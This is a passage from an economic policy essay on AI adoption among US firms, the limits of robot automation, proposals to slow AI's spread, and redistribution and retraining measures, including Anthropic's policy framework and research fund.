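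Adoption has grown slowly since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May. TechInformed reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier.

Older Census figures are lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that used AI for marketing might have answered no. Joining the older and newer figures in one chart would therefore show a false jump in AI use.

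Surveys of workers and executives find higher rates of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* (Jacobs) reports that 12 percent of workers in a Gallup survey that autumn used AI daily and about a quarter used it at least several times a week. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, 78 percent of those in the United States said their company used some AI technology. Across the four countries, these executives used AI themselves for only about an hour and a half a week, according to the Japanese technology site @IT.

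Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September. But in the survey Allen used, adoption grew fastest in the quarter that ended in November, so the decline was either brief or a quirk of one survey.

Adoption varies by industry. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent use AI, while adoption is lower in manufacturing, retail and wholesale. The differences between countries depend on the measure. Among the executives, adoption was 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia, the lowest of the four countries. Yet Australians use Claude about four times as much as their share of the working-age population would predict, according to slides from Anthropic. Israel ranks first, at seven times.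 Income is a key predictor of use. Within the United States, Appel and colleagues found that the states were becoming more alike in how much they use Claude.

### Why a firm that uses AI may use it little

An accounting firm counts as an adopter in the Census data whether one partner drafts emails with AI or AI agents process every invoice, so the Institute's model starts with diffusion of 10 percent instead of 18 percent.

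Most adopters seem closer to the first firm. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to augment tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

AI use also varies between people who do the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow", because workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do. They warn that measures based on chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities shared by many occupations. The Economic Index relies on chat logs, so it may make AI use look more evenly spread than it is.

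Employees often start using AI before their employer has a plan for it. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey of small-business workers in which 19 percent said employees had mostly driven adoption and 11 percent said management had. About one in ten had been offered formal training, and only 6 percent of the AI users automated whole workflows with little human involvement. Large companies have a similar problem. Executives told Peck (2026), for *AI's anti-change agents*, that most firms had bought their staff access to AI but had not worked out what to do next. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* lists the usual obstacles, including messy data, privacy concerns and the difficulty of redesigning an organization.

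How deeply firms use AI probably matters more for jobs than how many firms use it. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, but reductions were more common among firms that had built AI into many functions or invested heavily in it. Workers' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link to job cuts once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those two factors. These are correlations, and firms that were already cutting staff may have turned to AI to cope. Still, they suggest that employment could start to fall at firms that already use AI, with no change in the headline adoption rate.

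### Large firms, tiny firms and open models

The agenda leaves open whether AI will favor large companies or tiny teams. So far, large firms use AI more. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows Census data up to August 2026, in which about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it. Commercially successful firms also tend to use AI more broadly. AI could therefore widen the gap between leading firms and the rest, though successful firms may use it more because they have more money to spend on it. The agenda also covers effects on markups and the labor share, which these adoption surveys do not measure.

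There is little sign yet of three people doing the work of 300. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through its training program, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the users had not changed their workforce because of AI, while 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added them. These owners are not typical of small-business owners.

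Small firms seem to be growing with fewer new staff. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that six in ten AI users produced more without adding people, and that firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Frequent users estimated that using AI instead of outside help saved them the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue, but that they lost 7 percent of revenue because their own customers did the same. Bookkeeping is among the four most common uses, so some of the money saved would presumably have gone to bookkeepers who run small businesses themselves.

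The agenda also includes questions about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. They could bring AI to firms and countries that can't afford the leading products. Carollo and colleagues cite data in which fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI, and fewer than 6 percent of the businesses covered, used open models or associated platforms. However, open models have recently become much more common on low-cost platforms that serve heavy users, which may be an early sign of a wider shift.

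### How far robots could extend automation

Office software can spread quickly because firms don't have to build anything, but automating physical work requires robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how well current robots could perform each task in American jobs. Physical tasks take up 46 percent of working hours, and robots can do about three quarters of that work, or 34 percent of all hours.

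Most of that is possible only in limited settings. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Where robots can do the work | Share of physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Only in places built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| In tidier workplaces such as warehouses, or in unpredictable ones such as streets | 23.9% |
| Nowhere yet | 26.3% |

Cost limits the spread of robots even more, because they are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. A robot that packs goods by hand costs about $45,400 a year, compared with $49,000 for a person, but replacing a welder, cleaner or dishwasher would cost roughly four to six times as much as employing one. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, the share of cost-competitive tasks will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Even a further 20 percent drop in price would raise the share only to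 about 0.8 percent, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

The 40 years may be far too long. At 3 percent a year, prices take 40 years to fall by about 70 percent, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average cost of humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72 percent in two years, from 2023 to 2025. Robots also have to be reliable, though, and it is much harder to build one that repeats a task hundreds of times a day for years than one that manages it once. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the evidence for the research group Epoch AI, found that companies had deployed robots commercially for navigation, such as food delivery, but not for most industrial and household tasks.

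For the next few years, this evidence supports the assumption in the Institute's model that displaced office workers could still find physical jobs. It is less reassuring for someone who needs to retrain for a thirty-year career.

### What "dials" on AI could be

The agenda's most unusual question is whether AI companies and government could adjust the speed of AI's spread in each sector, much as central banks adjust interest rates. The Institute also mentions forward guidance, in which a central bank tells the public what it expects to do. It does not specify what the equivalents for AI would be, but several are easy to imagine for accounting:

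| Control | How it could slow job losses in accounting | Who could operate it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Offer bookkeeping agents to a limited number of firms at first | AI companies |
| Price | Charge more for agents that work alone than for AI that assists a bookkeeper | AI companies |
| Licensing | Require a qualified person to approve every set of accounts | Government |
| Tax | Tax AI that replaces staff | Government |
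| Incentives | Pay firms that retrain staff or spread job cuts over several years | Government |
| Advance notice | Announce new abilities and release dates early | AI companies |

There is a reasonable economic case for some delay. An accounting firm that replaces ten bookkeepers saves their wages but does not pay for the months they spend looking for work. If many firms do this at once, everyone's search takes longer. Each firm may therefore automate faster than is good for workers and firms as a whole. In the example at the start of this section, stretching the decline from four years to six would reduce layoffs by two thirds.

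But the benefit would go mainly to people who already have jobs. Firms would hire almost no beginners for six years instead of four, although graduates looking for work would compete with fewer laid-off bookkeepers.

Raising prices or taxes would also affect some kinds of automation much more than others. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents and a person costs $30, AI would still be much cheaper after a tenfold price increase. For the packing robot, an 8 percent tax would be enough to make a person cheaper. A tax therefore mostly stops automation that saves little money. That could be an advantage, since this "so-so" automation eliminates jobs without adding much output, but a tax would hardly slow the kind of AI Amodei worries about.

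### Who could turn them

An AI company acting alone could do little to control AI's spread, because its customers could switch to a competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to charge law firms more, or to sell them less, they could violate US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict supply together. They might have to defend the agreement in court even if they meant to protect paralegals' jobs. The government could authorize such an agreement by law, which may be why the agenda mentions a partnership. It could also use taxes and incentives, which would not require the companies to coordinate.

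Open models would weaken any control that works through AI companies' own products. Few American firms use open models now, but more would have a reason to start if the companies raised prices or restricted access. Developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A rule requiring a licensed accountant to approve accounts would be less affected, because it would apply whichever model had prepared them.

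Sectors may also be the wrong unit for controlling AI's spread. Jacobs cites research by Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who identified about 6.1 million American workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI and who have few transferable skills and little savings. Many do administrative and clerical work, which exists in hospitals, factories and law firms. Slowing AI in the legal sector would protect a clerk at a law firm but not one with the same job at a hospital.

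A central bank can see inflation figures every month, but a policymaker controlling AI's spread would need to know how many jobs AI was eliminating in each sector. Economists still disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in young people's employment since 2022, so the policymaker could easily slow AI in a sector that was losing jobs for another reason.

Delay would also harm people outside the labor market. Slower adoption in medicine could make patients wait longer for a diagnosis, and small firms would keep paying for outside help they could otherwise do without. Gans objects that Acemoglu's proposed safety limits would stop people from experimenting. That objection applies at least as strongly to limits meant to protect jobs, because nobody knows in advance which uses will create new work.

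The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a company deciding how quickly AI reaches accountants and lawyers is also deciding which of them keep their jobs, though neither group elected it. The company would also have a financial interest in the decision, since it could hold back in sectors where it earns little and call this restraint. An elected government has a better claim to make such choices, though well-organized professions might persuade it to protect them while clerks and call center staff got no protection.

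Other proposals to slow AI have different aims. The Windfall Trust describes a plan for tradable limits on computing power in the United States and China. These limits would affect the whole economy, with no way to exempt a particular sector. The plan's supporters still project growth of 50 percent in 2032. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 for security and alignment reasons, not to protect jobs.

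Anthropic came closest to answering its own question in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If unemployment is around 5 percent, it favors incentives for firms that keep and redeploy their workers. If unemployment is around 10 percent and AI is becoming a general substitute for labor, it wants policymakers to consider the pace of the rollout, for example by rewarding firms that displace workers gradually. It also wrote that voluntary efforts by companies could not replace a government response that holds all companies to the same standard.

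This gives the main role to government, which avoids most of the antitrust problem and some of the concern about private power. The timing is less convincing. Spreading out job losses works best while firms can still shrink by not replacing people who leave. By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, many layoffs would already have happened.

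## Who receives the gains, and what to do for displaced workers

In its May agenda, the Institute asks which "pre- or re-distributive mechanisms" could spread the gains from AI. Predistribution changes who earns the income, through ownership, training or bargaining power, while redistribution adjusts incomes afterwards through taxes and benefits.

Suppose an accounting firm replaces ten bookkeepers, who cost $600,000 a year, with AI that costs $100,000. Its owners gain $500,000 a year. A government could tax that gain and pay the bookkeepers benefits. Or the bookkeepers might already own shares in the firm, have a contract that entitles them to part of the savings, or have trained for work the firm still needs. Training and bargaining for such contracts help only while employers need people. Shares can pay out even if employers no longer do, but people have to own them before the profits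 arrive.

### Anthropic's three cases

In June 2026, Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States, with different measures for three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, easier entry to licensed occupations |
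| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, support for workers in the hardest-hit sectors, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching, and possibly basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity, paid for by new taxes |

Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and take one that pays less. If a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 can find only a $45,000 job, the government might pay half the difference for two years. Anthropic cites American evidence that such programs pay for themselves, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

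The investment accounts would build on those the government already opens for children. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and exposed workers first, and to let the accounts hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. At a 5 percent return, $1,000 would grow to only about $1,280 in five years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

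In the 10 percent case, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance automatically and uniformly across states, so that workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress. It cites evidence from the 2008 recession and the pandemic that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. But many states run the program on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic, so an automatic rule would help only if states modernized those systems first.

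A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public services or go directly to citizens. Anthropic does not yet advocate this or any other specific policy for the third case. It also warns that some of the early measures tie income to having a job, and so could do harm if job losses turned out to be permanent.

### When each stage would begin

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share, but sets no thresholds for them.

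The Institute's scenario model shows how much this could miss. In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by about four percentage points but unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent, so the country would stay in the first case. In the version of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts at once, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI, yet unemployment is 3.1 percent. Even the standard extreme scenario, with unemployment at 11.9 percent, would count only as the middle case, because unemployment briefly reached almost 15 percent in 2020.

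Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in 2009, when it reached 10 percent. People need unemployment insurance in any recession, so the cause matters more for rules that slow the spread of AI, because those rules would do nothing about a banking crisis.

### People who were never hired

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff all require a previous job, so a graduate whom no accounting firm will hire qualifies for none of them. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for such people if they can document a long search for work, but only in the 10 percent case.

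That would probably be too late, because the payroll data show that beginners can fall far behind while national unemployment stays near 4 percent. A better trigger would be a statistic about beginners, such as the share of graduates who find work in their field within a year. The tax credits might even hurt beginners, because a firm paid to keep its current bookkeepers has less reason to hire a new one.

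Subsidies for hiring beginners would address the problem more directly. American Compass, a conservative policy group, proposes paying employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, points to France in a paper described by Workshift. With a large subsidy for each apprentice, France more than doubled the number of apprentices to a million in five years. Lipson warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that training can't by itself replace missing jobs.

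Anthropic's *Claude Corps* describes the company's own program for people starting their careers. Anthropic is spending $150 million to place 1,000 people with less than two years of full-time work experience at nonprofits for a year, each on a salary of $85,000. The first 100 were due to start in October 2026. The offer is generous, but it has only 1,000 places, and about two million Americans earn a bachelor's degree every year. The program also promotes Anthropic's product, because the fellows learn to use Claude and the nonprofits get free credits for it. The nonprofit Social Finance will measure the results.

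### What retraining achieves

Retraining is the most popular policy for dealing with job losses from AI. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff combined the results of 56 randomized American studies of retraining. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* reports that offering someone a training place raises their chance of having a job by 2 to 3 percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Workshift, citing the full report, gives slightly lower averages of 2 points and $800.

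A place in one of these programs costs about $13,000. The government gets back more than half of that through higher taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly break even for society as a whole. But they are far too weak for a crisis. In the Institute's extreme scenario, about 14 million more Americans are unemployed than without AI. Offering all of them an average program would cost roughly $180 billion and, if the programs worked as well as in the studies, would lower the unemployment rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

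The result would probably be worse for office workers. Most people in the studies were young or had low incomes, and they spent about six months training for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. A senior accountant might need years of retraining to earn as much as before.

Other research has found an effect of similar size. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an analysis of 40 programs, found that they raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied the main federal workforce program and concluded that it isn't equipped to move large numbers of people between industries. But they stress that only a very small share of participants received formal retraining, so their result is better evidence about that program than about retraining in general.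 Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, are more optimistic. They found that many occupations are "AI-retrainable", and that people gained mainly by moving into work less exposed to AI.

A few "sector programs" do much better, raising pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. They screen applicants intensively, let employers help decide what to teach, and track which skills local firms need. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relationships with employers can take years to build. Screening also means they can't take everyone. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend quickly expanding one of the best programs for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. This would at least show whether the program can grow, before a crisis makes expansion urgent.

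Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, combined training with income support and help with moving. The evidence for it is limited, and Equitable Growth (2026) calls past efforts to help people hurt by trade largely unsuccessful. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have proposed a version for automation that would start at about $700 million a year. At $13,000 per person, that would train about 54,000 people a year. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI already replaces about 25,000 jobs a month.

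### Who would pay

Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share". The possible sources of money it lists for the third case include a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes, and levies on AI companies' revenue, computing power or tokens.

New taxes may be necessary because governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose they taxed wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but much more of it goes to capital, so tax revenue would rise by only about 20 percent. Revenue would be a smaller share of output, while many more people would need support.

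A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of national output. That is less than a third of the extra output in the extreme scenario, but more than all the extra output in the substantial scenario. Basic income is therefore hard to afford unless AI produces far more growth than anyone has observed so far.

Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution raises a different objection in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, asking why anyone would still police the streets or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. At $1,000 a month, most nurses would presumably keep working, but a displaced engineer would still lose most of their income. Paying everyone the same amount can't easily avoid both problems, which is a good argument for also giving displaced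 workers temporary help.

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. President Trump also said that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public. At current values, such a fund would not pay much. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026. If the fund owned a tenth of the company and paid out 4 percent of the stake's value each year, each American would receive about $11 annually. The payments would become important only if AI companies grew many times larger, in which case the public would benefit from having acquired the shares early.

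Other proposals would tax AI or capital directly. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying a tax on tokens sold to users while people are still the economy's main consumers. They think a tax on computing power might work better if AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources. The tax expert David Gamage would add a low tax on business wealth, and argues that governments that act first will be better able to help their residents. One reason to act early is that new taxes can take years to pass, and AI companies may have more political influence by then.

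The main argument against acting now is that such taxes discourage investment. In the Institute's model, workers earn more when firms can add capital easily, so a tax that made data centers more expensive could reduce the average wage as well as growth. Taxing profits that come from market power would do less damage, though those profits are hard to separate from the ordinary return on investment.

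### Growth, bargaining and the economists' statement

People who favor growth with few new programs would start by removing obstacles. The economist Tyler Cowen supports faster permitting, including for energy projects, and Anthropic has campaigned for faster approval of data centers and power lines. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center points out that American firms can immediately deduct the cost of AI systems from their taxes but face restrictions on deducting training. Treating the two equally would give firms one less reason to replace workers with AI, and it would not require a new agency.

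This approach makes most sense if AI destroys few jobs overall. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, reported by Platformer in July, eight expected no net change in jobs, five a net loss and three a net gain. The approach is less convincing for the individuals who lose their jobs, because they would still need other work.

Labor unions can negotiate over how employers use AI before anyone loses a job. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Such agreements can protect the people they cover, but only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Anthropic has promised to consult unions, but its framework doesn't propose strengthening workers' bargaining rights. This omission matters because bargaining could give workers a share of the gains even when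 unemployment stays low.

Economists widely share the concern. Sixteen Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 statement *We Must Act Now*. The statement warns of an economic transformation and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI toward complementing people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

Acemoglu signed the statement and Brynjolfsson helped organize it, although they disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. They could agree partly because the statement doesn't propose a particular policy. It is good evidence that leading economists think governments should prepare, but it doesn't help a government choose between wage insurance and a tax on tokens.

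### Research that an AI company pays for

Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund is supposed to find out which of these policies work. In July, Anthropic named five priorities:

- how firms can introduce AI in ways that benefit workers
- training and help with finding new work
- income support for people who lose their jobs to AI
- giving workers a stake in AI's growth before disruption arrives
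- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund may support a few dozen projects at most. Its predecessor gave researchers $10,000 to $50,000 each. Large grants can pay for experiments that few others could afford, such as a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a training program. But even this fund is small for some of the ideas on its list. Paying 1,000 people $24,000 a year for five years would cost $120 million. Such a trial also couldn't test Kinder's objection, because paying a few people in a city wouldn't leave its hospitals short of nurses.

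Critics of the fund doubt that a company should pay for research into the harm its own product may cause. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies says that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and calls for governments to do their own research. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, replies that the company runs its research and business teams separately and wants to be open about bad news.

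The retraining review is a point in Anthropic's favor. The company's own economist helped show that existing programs would fall short, even though an AI company would find it convenient to say that displaced workers can simply retrain. The fund also invites studies of taxes on computing power, and such taxes could cost Anthropic money.

But independence depends more on the rules than on a few good examples. When Anthropic announced its *Wellbeing research grants*, it promised that recipients would "work fully independently". The published agenda for the economic fund contains no such promise and does not name who will choose the projects. It does favor researchers who share results publicly as they go, which would make unwelcome findings harder to suppress. OpenAI's comparable program lets researchers control their study's design and analysis, but its *Economic Research Exchange request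 for proposals* requires them to coordinate publication with the company. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by letting an outside panel choose the projects and guaranteeing every recipient the right to publish. By late November, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page listed the fund's priorities but no grants.

### Life with less paid work

The Institute also asks what would give people meaning if paid work became less central, and what we can learn from populations where work has been scarce or optional.

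The classic study of scarce work is from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers did less with their free time once it was unlimited. Library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free, and men walked more slowly and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Women, who still had households to run, kept more structure in their days. But the villagers had also become very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

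A more recent experiment separates the effect of work from the effect of income. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Paid work improved wellbeing much more than money alone, and two thirds of those who worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend their time, so work may matter less to people with more choices.

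People who can afford to work less seem to cope well. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Most winners do not stop working. In an American trial that gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked only one or two fewer hours a week than a comparison group, and spent much of the extra time on leisure.

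None of these groups is much like a country where most people have a comfortable income and no employer needs them. Lottery winners choose how much to work, and their friends and neighbors still have jobs. The villagers of Marienthal lost their work together, but they were poor. Anthropic's fund is open to long trials of a livable income that would also record people's wellbeing, family life and use of time. A trial that included everyone in one town would come closer to the situation the Institute is asking about, though the residents would still know the money was going to end.
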